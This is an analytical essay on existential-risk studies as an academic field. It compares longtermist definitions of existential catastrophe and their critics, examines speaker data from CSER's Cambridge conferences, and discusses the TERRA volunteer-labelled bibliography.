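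Specialists who can do their own work without existential-risk studies may still need the field for questions that go beyond their expertise. For example, someone who models soot from burning cities and someone who models ash and gas from a volcano both want to know how long the world's grain would last, but neither is an expert on grain.

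## The case for a field defined by the long-term future

A small research centre can study only a few of the dangers to humanity. The weaknesses that Liu, Lauta and Maas listed ranged from flaws in computer chips to overfishing. A meeting place does little to help researchers choose among them, because the volcanologist and the lawyer will each have good reasons to think their own subject important. Longtermists argue that a field needs a criterion of what matters, and that the value of the long-term future supplies one. By this criterion, a danger belongs to the field if it could destroy most of that value, and it deserves attention in proportion to how much of the value researchers could save.

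A shared aim can unite an academic field. Surgeons and epidemiologists use very different methods, but both work in medicine because both want people to be healthy. The longtermist criterion could likewise explain why astronomers who track asteroids belong in the same field as computer scientists who study AI.

### How longtermists define existential risk

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, quotes Bostrom's original 2002 definition, which already covered both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of potential. Bostrom later specified that the extinction must be premature and the lost development desirable. Humanity will presumably die out some day, if only because the universe will run down, but Bostrom would count that as a success if humanity had achieved most of what it could by then.

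Bostrom's definition also covers futures in which people survive. In "permanent stagnation", humanity never reaches "technological maturity", which means close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches it but wastes the result, for instance if machines without consciousness replace people and leave a wealthy world with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom acknowledges that the facts alone are enough to identify extinction and stagnation, but that calling a future flawed requires a judgement about what is valuable.

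Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found a problem with the word "permanent". Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, yet the takeover was still the kind of event one would want to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed defining an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about in the world.

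If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth zero, a takeover that leaves a 1% chance of escape reduces the expected value from 100 to 1. Because of that 99% loss, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If the regime instead eliminates any chance of escape, the expected value falls from 1 to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as another existential catastrophe, because all the remaining expected value is lost.

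The definition leaves open how large a fraction is enough. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, made it more exact by comparing each event with the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Roughly, an event is an existential catastrophe if:

loss of expected value from the event > α × loss of expected value from immediate extinction

Here α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague. Greaves acknowledges that the comparison picks out terrible events only if extinction would be terrible. Someone who thought it wouldn't be would need a different benchmark.

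Greaves also had to separate causes from evidence. Suppose a dictatorship secretly uses AI to make itself permanent, and people find out years later. The news sharply lowers any reasonable estimate of the future's value, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence of.

### The expected-value argument

Longtermists use expected value to compare projects as well as to define catastrophes. Suppose 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people may yet live. One project would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. Another would cut the chance of a smaller disaster by one in a hundred. That disaster would kill 800 million people but leave the rest able to recover.

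The extinction project saves 100 million lives in expectation (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶), and the disaster project saves 8 million (800 million × 0.01). The extinction project does more than twelve times as much good, although it changes the odds by only a ten-thousandth as much.

Many longtermists would consider 100 trillion a cautious figure. Bostrom assumed that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. If future minds run on computers and spread through space, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. From such figures he derived a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

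The comparison between the two projects depends heavily on what one assumes.

| Assumption | Lives saved by the extinction project | Lives saved by the disaster project |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people now alive count | 8,000 | 8 million |
| 10¹⁴ people will live if humanity avoids this danger | 100 million | 8 million |
| The same, but later dangers leave only a 1% chance that those people will live | 1 million | 8 million |
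| 10¹⁴ people will live, and the disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to extinction | 100 million | 108 million |

Someone who counts only present people should consider the disaster project a thousand times better. But even someone who counts future people equally might choose it, if humanity is likely to die out soon from some other cause. Bostrom recognises that anyone who does this calculation must also estimate the chance of later ruin.

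The last row matters most for building a field. If the disaster has even a small chance of leading to extinction, preventing it does as much for the long-term future as the extinction project and also saves 8 million people. The size of that chance depends on whether damaged societies recover, so a consistent longtermist has good reason to employ historians and disaster researchers.

Very large numbers cause a different problem. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a project that will almost certainly fail can have a higher expected value than one that would certainly save a billion people. Cremer and Kemp relate this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a man who says he is a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certainly lying, but by expected value Pascal should hand the wallet over. Longtermists usually reply that they do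 not rely on tiny probabilities, because dangers such as advanced AI are likely enough to deserve attention. Cremer and Kemp point out that this reply, which may be right about AI, doesn't help anyone decide which unlikely dangers to ignore.

### From extinction to artificial intelligence

Expected value gives researchers a reason to work on extinction, but they still have to choose among its possible causes. Bostrom set most natural dangers aside. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so it is unlikely to be wiped out by them in the next hundred. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most one in 2,000 per century for extinction from natural hazards. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind over the next century at one in six. Dangers that people create account for most of the difference, and Ord considered AI the largest of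 them.

Bostrom accepted that no rigorous statistical method could give probabilities for the more speculative dangers, but argued that a danger is not negligible just because it is hard to measure. If you cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, you have a reason to stay out. Even a reassuring calculation may be wrong. Suppose physicists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated.

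Effective altruists, whose influence on the field Beard and Torres describe as its second wave, also consider neglectedness and tractability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people study climate change and 100 study AI safety, and that doubling the research on either would reduce existential risk by the same amount. One more researcher would add 0.01% to the work on climate but 1% to the work on AI, and so would reduce the risk about a hundred times as much by working on AI. Even if doubling the climate research reduced the risk fifty times as much as doubling the AI research, the researcher would still achieve twice as much on AI.

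Neglectedness is a sensible guide for a donor or a student, but it is an awkward basis for a field. If enough people take up AI safety, it will no longer be neglected, and new researchers who follow the same rule will choose other subjects. A university that has just created a permanent post in AI safety cannot reassign it so easily.

### Values that few people share

In *Democratising Risk*, completed in December 2021, Cremer and Kemp argued that longtermists had built their own values into the definition of the subject. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major technological progress, just as it would be if a nuclear war killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would consider the two morally equivalent.

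Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that the underlying values are unusual. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. But neither survey covers the general public, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

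Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot identify threats to their potential before they know what it is. The objection matters little for asteroids, because a large enough impact would ruin almost any future that anyone wants. But if governments slowed technological progress, a transhumanist might consider this a threat to humanity's potential, while someone else might consider it a precaution.

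Cremer and Kemp instead want to separate research on the causes of global catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Researchers could then work together to estimate the chance of extinction without agreeing on what future humanity should aim for. Cremer and Kemp also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider the policies that researchers recommend, because governments could use the fear of extinction to justify extreme measures. One of their examples is Bostrom's suggestion that humanity might need worldwide surveillance to survive the invention of an easily made weapon.

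Bostrom had already answered part of this criticism in 2013, when he argued that one need not be a utilitarian to care about existential risk. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which an existential catastrophe would end or cripple. Someone who thinks public policy should come from democratic discussion could also support the research, since most people now alive would plausibly favour reducing the risk if they thought about it carefully.

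This is a good defence of research on extinction. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral views support such research, but they deny that those views also give the far future overwhelming priority. Bostrom grants that the priority may vary substantially between moral theories, so his reply supports the field much more than it supports ranking the field's topics by the number of future lives.

Greaves, without naming Cremer and Kemp, considers a related proposal to define existential catastrophe in purely factual terms. Greaves sees no clear advantage in it, because researchers can use a definition that involves values to find the events that matter most, and then analyse those events in more neutral terms. In practice this is fairly close to what Cremer and Kemp want. The remaining dispute is about who chooses the events. If longtermists choose them, a research centre may analyse an AI takeover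 neutrally but have nobody studying soil.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that the longtermist approach encourages dangerous technology, because its followers regard a failure to develop as a catastrophe. But the arithmetic does not support hurrying. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space colonisation by more than ten million years. Anyone who accepts that should be willing to wait for safer AI. Cremer and Kemp make a stronger point when they complain that longtermists dismissed bans and moratoriums as unrealistic without much evidence. Political scientists could test whether such measures are realistic.

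### Sudden dangers and slow ones

Karin Kuhlemann's objection is about which dangers attract attention. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2018), she questioned whether existential risks are much more pressing than other global catastrophic risks. According to Nathaniel Cooke's summary for an effective altruism forum, her "sexy" risks are sudden and involve technology as the cause, the cure or both, while her "unsexy" risks are slow and preventing them may require large social changes. People adjust their idea of what is normal as the damage accumulates, so a farmer may not notice that the soil is slightly thinner than it was ten years ago.

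In *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, her recorded talk at the second Cambridge conference, Kuhlemann (2019) said that the sexy risks get more resources and air time for reasons that are not necessarily rational. If she is right, a field whose members study what strikes them as important will have many experts on AI and too few on soil. Her main example was overpopulation. Cooke notes that the great majority of researchers in the field do not take it seriously. That may illustrate Kuhlemann's point, but they may also have considered the problem and disagreed with her. Her explanation of why researchers would neglect overpopulation is not evidence that it is a large risk.

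Longtermists can answer that slow environmental problems already have large research communities, so an extra researcher may achieve more elsewhere. This is reasonable, but soil scientists don't ordinarily ask whether erosion could bring down civilisation. Longtermist definitions also leave room for slow dangers. Greaves includes climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord would devote some resources to disasters that could make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one.

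Kuhlemann's criticism is stronger against how researchers estimate probabilities. It is easier to imagine a machine that kills everyone than to trace the many steps from poor soil to the collapse of a society. Cremer and Kemp similarly complained that researchers favoured speculative dangers because these came with a more complete story, and described advanced AI as a system nobody had built. Researchers can now experiment on very capable AI systems, so work on AI is much less speculative than it was in 2021, but they still cannot test the final steps from a dangerous system to human extinction.

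### Four cases

One can test whether the rival definitions pick out the same subject by applying each to the same events.

| Case | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Human extinction | Deaths of a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid suddenly kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dictatorship rules the world permanently | Yes, if it prevents a desirable future | Yes, if it removes most of the future's value | No | Only if the takeover kills that many |
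| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, and the survivors recover | No | No, unless recovery looked unlikely at the time | No | Yes |
| The world slowly loses its topsoil | Only if the damage to humanity's prospects is permanent and drastic | Only if most of the future's expected value goes with it | Only if nobody survives | Depends on how one counts the deaths |

The agreement about extinction is incomplete. Suppose that intelligent machines replace human beings and live long and happy lives. Humans would be extinct, but this might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which refers to Earth-originating intelligent life of any kind. Greaves agrees that it need not be one. A researcher who wanted to prevent the death of everyone now alive would hardly accept that conclusion.

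Judgments of the dictatorship also depend on values. If the regime kept everyone comfortable but prevented further technological progress, Bostrom would call it a form of permanent stagnation. Someone with more modest hopes for technology might be appalled by the loss of freedom but tolerate the lack of new inventions.

At the worst point of the pandemic, people would not know that society was going to recover. If the chance of permanent collapse were then 60%, and collapse would destroy nearly all the future's value, the expected loss would be nearly 60% of that value. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, with a threshold of 50%, the pandemic would be an existential catastrophe. The recovery would be the opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe", a term they based on the word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for a sudden turn for the better.

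Topsoil loss is the hardest case. Suppose that over two centuries it reduces the number of people the Earth can feed from ten billion to four billion, and the limit lasts as long as humanity does. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of lives, 60% of that value is lost, which meets a threshold of 50% but not one of 90%. But if engineers learn to grow food without soil 300 years later, the loss is trivial on a scale of a billion years, and neither longtermist definition applies.

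If farms fail quickly, billions may starve, but if families have fewer children as food becomes scarce, the population could fall by six billion without anyone dying early. Counting deaths is therefore not enough to identify a catastrophe. The catastrophe would also be hard to date, which is awkward for Cotton-Barratt and Ord because they define it as an event.

### Disagreements that change the research

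The difference between Bostrom's definition and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's is mostly one of wording. Greaves argues that they are equivalent once one understands "potential" properly. If "potential" meant the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship that humanity had a 1% chance of escaping would destroy none of it. A definition that avoids this result has to take account of probabilities, which means using expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do.

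Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves observed that the definitions usually agree, and recommended using "extinction risk" wherever that term was sufficient. A researcher can also keep Bostrom's definition and study only part of what it covers. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) quotes his definition, then limits its review to scenarios that relate to extinction and treats the two terms as interchangeable.

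Whether to include dictatorships is a more practical question. A centre that studied only extinction would have little use for an expert on surveillance or one-party states, except where such a regime made a war that could cause extinction more likely. Under either longtermist definition, surveillance and one-party states would be among the main subjects of study.

Researchers who disagree about the pandemic could still do much of the same work, because a faster vaccine would help whether a disease threatened a tenth of humanity or all of it. They would probably disagree about an island refuge for a few thousand people, which would do almost nothing for the 800 million but might prevent extinction in a much worse pandemic. A longtermist might well pay for the refuge, but a health minister with a limited budget would have better uses for the money.

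A definition of "existential risk" cannot settle how much weight to give future lives. Two centres could agree on the definition and on every probability, yet hire different people because one gives each of 100 trillion possible lives the same weight as a present one and the other does not. Both would still need many of the same facts. An agronomist can estimate how long the soil will last, and an engineer can estimate how soon people could manage without it, whatever they think about the far future.

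## Which disciplines and institutions took part

Each of the three views implies a different conference. If the field were a separate discipline, many of the same people would come back every two years. If it were a meeting place, volcanologists, lawyers and engineers would give a paper and then return to their own departments. If the long-term future set the priorities, AI would probably fill much of the programme, because Ord considers it the largest danger and many effective altruists give it priority. CSER's programmes and speaker lists can be used to check these predictions, although they list only the speakers, not the audience.

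Hardly any attendance figures are public. An artist who was invited in 2018 said that about eighty people received invitations. CSER announced that tickets for the 2024 conference had sold out but did not say how many there were. The summary of the centre's quarterly report for April 2017, CSER (2017), mentions the first conference but gives no attendance figure.

### The speakers in numbers

CSER published full programmes for 2022 and 2024, but only lists of the main speakers for 2016 and 2020. The 2016 list, for example, leaves out the younger researchers who answered the call for papers from CRASSH (2016). The table omits 2018 because that year's list has nine names and no affiliations, and 2026 because the announcements name no speakers.

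The table counts each person once per conference, under the first organisation that CSER lists after their name. It covers keynotes, talks and panels but not session chairs, posters or the 2022 lightning talks, for which the programme gives no speaker affiliations. Location means the country where the organisation is based.

Each speaker's subject comes from their post or biography or, failing that, from the title of their talk. This method is rough. Jo Husbands, for example, counts as a scientist because she worked for the Board on Life Sciences at the United States National Academies, although she dealt with policy on the misuse of research. Another person might classify three or four speakers in each column differently.

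| | 2016 (partial) | 2020 (partial) | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speakers counted** | 13 | 16 | 24 | 38 |
| **Cambridge affiliation** | | | | |
| CSER | 2 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Elsewhere in the university | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Kind of organisation** | | | | |
| University, including Cambridge | 7 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| Charity, think tank, academy or research institute | 5 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| National government | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
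| United Nations or other international body | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Company | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Location** | | | | |
| Britain | 6 | 4 | 18 | 16 |
| United States | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Another country | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| International or unclear | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| **Subject** | | | | |
| Natural science, computing, engineering or health | 8 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| History, philosophy or other humanities | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
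| Social science, law, policy or practice | 4 | 5 | 17 | 23 |

Scientists and engineers were the largest group in 2016, when CSER gave a day each to AI, the environment and bioengineering. CSER listed the climate physicist Tim Palmer, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and the biodiversity researcher Tim Newbold among the keynote speakers. By 2022 people who worked on policy, law, security or communication far outnumbered the scientists, and they still did in 2024. The scientists would still be a minority in 2024 if four of the others were reclassified as scientists.

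The change partly reflects the topics, since a session on intergovernmental governance will attract people who study governance. But it still weakens the case that the conferences brought together all the relevant disciplines. Liu, Lauta and Maas's list of weaknesses includes problems for volcanologists, food scientists and agronomists to study, but few of them were main speakers in either year.

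The second surprise is that 20 of the 38 speakers in 2024 worked outside universities. Of the other 18, ten were at Cambridge and only eight at other universities. Some of the outside organisations work mainly on catastrophes, such as the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that studies how people could eat if the usual food supply failed. Others have a much wider remit, such as Chatham House, a British foreign-policy think tank. A community like this can produce good research, but it would struggle to reproduce itself in the way Turner describes, because charities and think tanks do not ordinarily award degrees.

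CSER says the conferences are for researchers and policymakers, but the four speaker lists include only two people who worked for a national government at the time: Lindley Johnson of NASA in 2020 and Joachim Isacsson of the British Ministry of Defence in 2022. Claire Craig, who had worked for the British government's chief scientific adviser, had moved to the Royal Society by the time she spoke. Other officials may well have attended without speaking. Of the three speakers from companies, one worked in insurance, one was a journalist and one ran research on catastrophes in New Zealand. No speaker came from an AI company.

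### How much of the programme CSER gave itself

In 2022, 12 of the 24 main speakers belonged to CSER, counting Rees, a co-founder, and two research affiliates. According to the timetable in CSER's programme, people from the centre gave about five hours of individual talks, and outsiders gave about the same. CSER's researchers also led all three afternoon workshops, which took another six hours, and filled five of the nine panel places, including all three on the panel about COVID-19 and other disasters.

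This was reasonable for a meeting where CSER wanted to present the results of its own project, but it makes the conference weaker evidence of a wider field, because a centre can always fill a programme with its own staff.

In 2024 CSER's share fell to 7 of 38. The fall was greatest in the main sessions, which CSER had opened to submissions. It supplied only 2 of the 27 speakers there. It had a larger part in the panels, filling 6 of the 11 places, including two of the three on the panel about the field's recent history. Outsiders therefore presented most of the research, while CSER's own people still did much of the talking about what the field was and where it should go.

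The lists for 2016 and 2020 can't show whether 2022 was unusual, because CSER compiled them mainly to advertise its guests and may have left out staff who chaired a session or gave a short talk.

### Historians and disaster specialists

The 2020 conference had a session on what researchers could learn from the past, but neither speaker was a historian. According to CSER, Francesco Calogero was secretary-general of Pugwash, the movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, from 1989 to 1997. He accepted its share of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. At the conference, he argued that nuclear deterrence makes a nuclear catastrophe more likely. Malcolm Potts, an emeritus professor of public health at Berkeley, called for action to slow population growth. Both had taken part in the debates they described, so they had first-hand evidence but also positions to defend.

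Professional historians joined the conference in 2024. Pierre Purseigle of the University of Warwick spoke on cities hit by war and disaster in the early twentieth century. Lukas Schemper, from a research centre in Berlin, covered a century of attempts by governments to manage disasters together, and Frank Gerits of Utrecht University traced the politics of environmental risk between rich and poor countries. CSER had asked for this kind of work in its call for submissions, so the historians' participation is good evidence that inviting particular kinds of work can change who takes part.

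The history talks are weaker evidence that historians and other researchers now work together. They were all in one session, on the second morning, and both of its chairs were historians. Researchers in other fields, such as volcanology, could have skipped it. Although the organisers had avoided giving each hazard its own day, they had in effect given history its own session.

Disaster specialists were more prominent. Mami Mizutori, who had recently stepped down as head of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gave the opening keynote, "Are we doing a better job to stay safe and alive?" Jackie Whyte of the European Commission's research service joined a panel on how local authorities can prepare for global risks. Virginia Murray's poster described standard definitions of hazards published by the same office and the International Science Council.

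This was more an expansion of older contacts than a new beginning. Jenty Kirsch-Wood had come from the disaster office in 2022, and IIASA's Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler had been a guest in 2018. The 2018 speakers also included Alexandra Freeman, who worked on how to explain risks to the public. Extinction researchers need tools for this as much as health services do, and CSER's *Communicating (Existential) Risks Responsibly (CCCR2018)* mentions one, a "risk ladder", which places a rare event beside more familiar ones so that people can grasp how unlikely it is.

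### Thin and missing subjects

Some standard topics almost disappeared from the talks in 2024. None of the 25 titles in the main sessions mentions pandemics, asteroids or volcanoes. In 2022, three lightning talks were about volcanoes, including one by the archaeologist Felix Riede on using a prehistoric eruption to build realistic disaster scenarios for Europe. A speaker on systemic risk in 2024 may well have discussed a pandemic without mentioning it in the title, but the programme offered little new research on how diseases spread.

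Few economists appear either, which is odd in a subject that has to compare the costs of preventing different disasters. The closest contribution to economics in 2024 was Katie Stewart's poster on how the finance sector could reduce catastrophic risks. Sadi Shanaah of Warwick presented a psychology poster on how people's politics change when they expect a global collapse. Food research was better represented, with an ALLFED speaker's review of a decade of work on foods that could survive a nuclear winter, and two posters on distributing food after a disaster and on expanding farmland.

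### Speakers from Africa, Latin America and Asia

Zabta Shinwari of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences was the only person on the 2016 list from an organisation in Asia, Africa or Latin America. In 2022 every main speaker worked for an organisation in Britain, the United States or Geneva. But in 2024 eleven speakers came from organisations in other countries, seven of them elsewhere in Europe and the other four in South Africa, Mexico, Israel and New Zealand.

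Tanja Hichert of Stellenbosch University spoke on African perspectives. Maximiliano Santana Rodríguez of the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Eilidh Kennedy described ways to involve the public in planning for climate catastrophe, and Mónica Ulloa Ruiz of a Spanish-language research organisation spoke about what Latin America could contribute. Pamla Gopaul of the African Union's development agency chaired a session. Researchers from the universities of Delhi and Kyoto brought posters.

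These speakers differ from others who studied the same regions from a distance, such as Sabuhi Essa, who spoke about flooding in the Himalayas but was based at Cambridge. Nobody in the main sessions came from an organisation in South or East Asia, where a large part of the world's population lives. Nobody in the coded lists or the 2024 posters was listed under an organisation in China or Russia. This is a serious gap for conferences on nuclear weapons and the governance of AI, because any treaty on either would need both governments. Visas, travel costs and political tension could all have contributed, but CSER has not published figures on who applied and who had to decline.

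Beard and Torres expected the field to diversify, and recommended that it recruit researchers from more academic backgrounds. A critic might still see it as made up of white men at a few rich universities. Conference programmes can be used to check only the universities, because names and job titles don't reliably indicate race or gender. In 2020, five of the nine university speakers were at Cambridge, Oxford or Johns Hopkins, with three from Johns Hopkins alone. The others included Sheri Wells-Jensen, a linguist at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, who spoke for CSER about who would be present in humanity's "grand futures".

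By 2024, charities and think tanks had done more than universities to widen the range of institutions taking part. The critic would therefore be right that few universities took part, but would overlook most of the speakers from outside universities.

### Where AI went

AI took up less of the programme after the first conference, somewhat more in 2022 and less again in the 2024 talks, then became a main theme for 2026.

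| Conference | AI in the programme |
|---|---|
| 2016 | One of three days; 2 of 13 listed speakers worked on it |
| 2018 | None of the five talk titles on CSER's page |
| 2020 | None of the seven session titles |
| 2022 | One of three panels; 5 of 24 main speakers; 3 of 24 lightning talks |
| 2024 | 2 of 25 session talks; 8 of 30 posters |
| 2026 | Part of one of three announced topics; one of four poster themes |

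The 2022 entries include talks about AI whose titles used another word, such as "superintelligence" or "alignment". The 2024 entries include only titles that name AI, which leaves out a poster on autonomous weapons. By either count, the conferences after 2016 were not mainly about AI. If longtermist priorities guided the field, the organisers did not apply them to their programmes in any simple way.

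The best-supported explanation is that the organisers chose other subjects. In its call for 2024, CSER asked for work on neglected hazards, and none of the five sessions was about AI alone. The posters suggest that many researchers were still interested in AI. If that year's 55 contributions, ten of them on AI, had been divided at random between talks and posters, two or fewer of the ten would have become talks only about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, but the numbers are small, and some researchers may have asked for a poster.

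Funding may partly explain why AI was prominent in 2016. The Future of Life Institute, which has a strong interest in AI, helped to pay for and organise the first conference, but CSER does not name it among the sponsors of the next three. However, there is no evidence that the institute asked for a day on AI, and CSER's founders had been worried about AI from the start.

AI researchers also had other places to meet. CSER held a separate workshop on AI in February 2017, two months after the first conference. By 2022 the centre also had a research programme on AI with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge centre, according to Jess Whittlestone's biography in CSER's programme. Specialists with their own workshops and programme have less need of a general conference, but nobody has shown that this is why any of them stayed away.

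The AI research also shifted toward governance. A professor of AI took part in the first conference, and in 2022 David Krueger, who studies machine learning, spoke about the dangers of larger and more capable systems. In 2024 most of the AI posters were about governance. Bill Anderson-Samways searched American federal agencies for regulations that could serve as precedents, and Charles Martinet drew lessons from history for international safety agreements. Rafael Kaufmann and Thomas Kopinski's talk on a quantitative framework for AI risk came closest to technical work. This research is useful to a conference on governance, but it leaves computer scientists with fewer colleagues there to debate their work with.

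### Who came back

From 2016 to 2024, CSER's lists and programmes name about 150 people who gave a talk, joined a panel, chaired a session or presented a poster. Only eleven of them appear at more than one conference:

| | Conferences |
|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg | 2020, 2022, 2024 |
| Martin Rees | 2020, 2022 |
| Matthew Rendall | 2018, 2022 |
| Catherine Rhodes | 2018, 2024 |
| Jessica Bland, Matt Boyd, James Ginns, Jenty Kirsch-Wood, Lara Mani, Lalitha Sundaram, Ross Tieman | 2022, 2024 |

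None of the 13 speakers listed for 2016 appears again. Of the 47 people in the 2022 programme, eight returned in 2024, and three of those worked at CSER. Only Sandberg spoke at three conferences, and by the third he had left Oxford for a centre in Stockholm.

The actual group of repeat participants is larger, because the early lists leave out most of the staff. Rhodes also helped to organise the 2016 meeting and, according to CSER's *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2019), opened the second. The report on that meeting by Beard and Rhodes credits six other researchers at the centre. If everyone who worked on the report attended, Beard, Kemp, Avin, Weitzdörfer and Ó hÉigeartaigh would also count as repeat participants, bringing the total to sixteen, ten of them from CSER.

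Most of the outsiders who came back had a continuing line of work. Rendall spoke about discounting the future in 2018 and four years later described nuclear war as a "predictable surprise". Boyd argued in 2022 that governments should include existential risks in their national risk assessments, and in 2024 he examined how New Zealand would cope with a nuclear war elsewhere. Tieman moved from failures in digital infrastructure to failures in food distribution. These people look like members of a field in the ordinary sense, since they keep pursuing a topic among the same people.

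Palmer, Gorna and Isacsson are more typical of the rest. Each spoke once, on a subject in which they already had a career, as one would expect at a meeting place. But organisers often avoid inviting the same keynote speaker twice, and someone who spoke in 2016 could have sat in the audience in 2024 without appearing in the programme. A low rate of return among speakers therefore does not prove that the community keeps changing.

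Some organisations also sent different people in different years. The Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that works on long-term governance, sent Max Stauffer in 2022 and Belinda Cleeland in 2024. The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm had Karim Jebari on the 2020 list and Emma Engström among the poster presenters in 2024. Some people who spoke at only one conference had other contact with CSER. Veerabhadran Ramanathan, a climate scientist on the 2020 list, had given a public lecture for CSER early in 2017. Wells-Jensen, Johnson and Doug Erwin spoke only in 2020 but later wrote for the centre's introductory book.

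## Whether the literature forms one field

Researchers can belong to one field without attending the same conferences if they read and cite one another's work. Two teams have tried to measure how far researchers on existential and global catastrophic risk do this. One team asked volunteers to label thousands of papers as relevant or irrelevant, then trained a computer model on the labels. The other compared the reference lists of documents that use the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk".

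### A bibliography labelled by volunteers

CSER started The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) because useful papers appear in fields as far apart as ecology and philosophy, and nobody has time to search them all. On its *About* page for the project, CSER explains that it did not simply use a search engine because two people can get different results for the same search, and outsiders cannot check how the engine ranks them.

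Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, described the procedure:

1. In 2017 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for terms ranging from "existential risk" to "doomsday". They took their first terms from an older bibliography and added more when the search missed papers that it listed.
2. Volunteers read titles and abstracts in random order, labelled each publication relevant or irrelevant, and noted which dangers it covered.
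3. The team trained a neural network on four fifths of the labelled abstracts, so that it could estimate the probability that a new paper was relevant. They tested it on the remaining fifth.
4. Each month a program repeated the search and emailed the volunteers the papers that the network rated as likely to be relevant. A paper entered the bibliography only after a person had checked it.

To qualify, a paper had to deal explicitly with a danger that could kill roughly ten million people or more, which is yet another threshold for a global catastrophe. It did not have to contain the words "existential risk". A study of the chance that an asteroid will kill everyone qualified, but one of the rocks left by an ancient impact did not. CSER sorted the dangers into fifteen categories and concentrated on ten. It left totalitarianism out of the ten, although a permanent dictatorship can count as an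 existential catastrophe under both longtermist definitions.

CSER let anyone volunteer to label publications, and it recruited people on social media and at a workshop during the 2018 Cambridge conference. It offered authorship to anyone who labelled at least 500 publications, which helps to explain why the paper has 24 authors. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had labelled 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 were marked relevant by at least one person.

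The team set the network at three levels of caution. The table shows the network's accuracy on the test papers at each level and how many of 2,758 unlabelled papers it selected.

| Setting | Share of relevant papers it found | Share of selected papers that were relevant | Papers selected from the 2,758 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

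With the high-recall setting, volunteers could skip more than half of the unlabelled papers and miss only about 4% of the relevant ones. About three quarters of what they read would still be irrelevant. The model therefore helps someone who wants a reasonably complete list, but it cannot replace human readers.

### Where the volunteers disagreed

The accuracy figures are calculated as if the volunteers' labels were correct, yet the volunteers often contradicted one another. At least two people had labelled 5,961 of the publications, and their average agreement was 87%. Agreement was this high mainly because everyone rejected 4,239 of them, as a search for "doom" finds many papers that are easy to reject.

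The volunteers could recognise what was clearly outside the field much more easily than they could agree on what was inside it. Agreement was only 56% for the 1,722 publications that at least one volunteer had accepted, with about as many people judging these papers irrelevant as relevant. Only 628 were accepted by two or more people.

They agreed most about biotechnology, at 74%. Agreement was also clearly above average for papers on AI, climate change, natural pandemics and dangers from space, but not for papers on volcanoes, ecosystem failure, or war and terrorism. Shackelford and colleagues suggested that some dangers might define the field more than others, and warned researchers not to marginalise the rest. The result for war and terrorism is surprising because the category included nuclear weapons, one of the subject's oldest concerns, but a volunteer might reasonably doubt that a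 particular terrorist attack could become a global catastrophe.

Eight of the 19 volunteers who had labelled at least 500 publications worked at CSER, so the volunteers were not a random sample of researchers. This makes their disagreement more striking, since one might expect so many colleagues to share a view of the subject.

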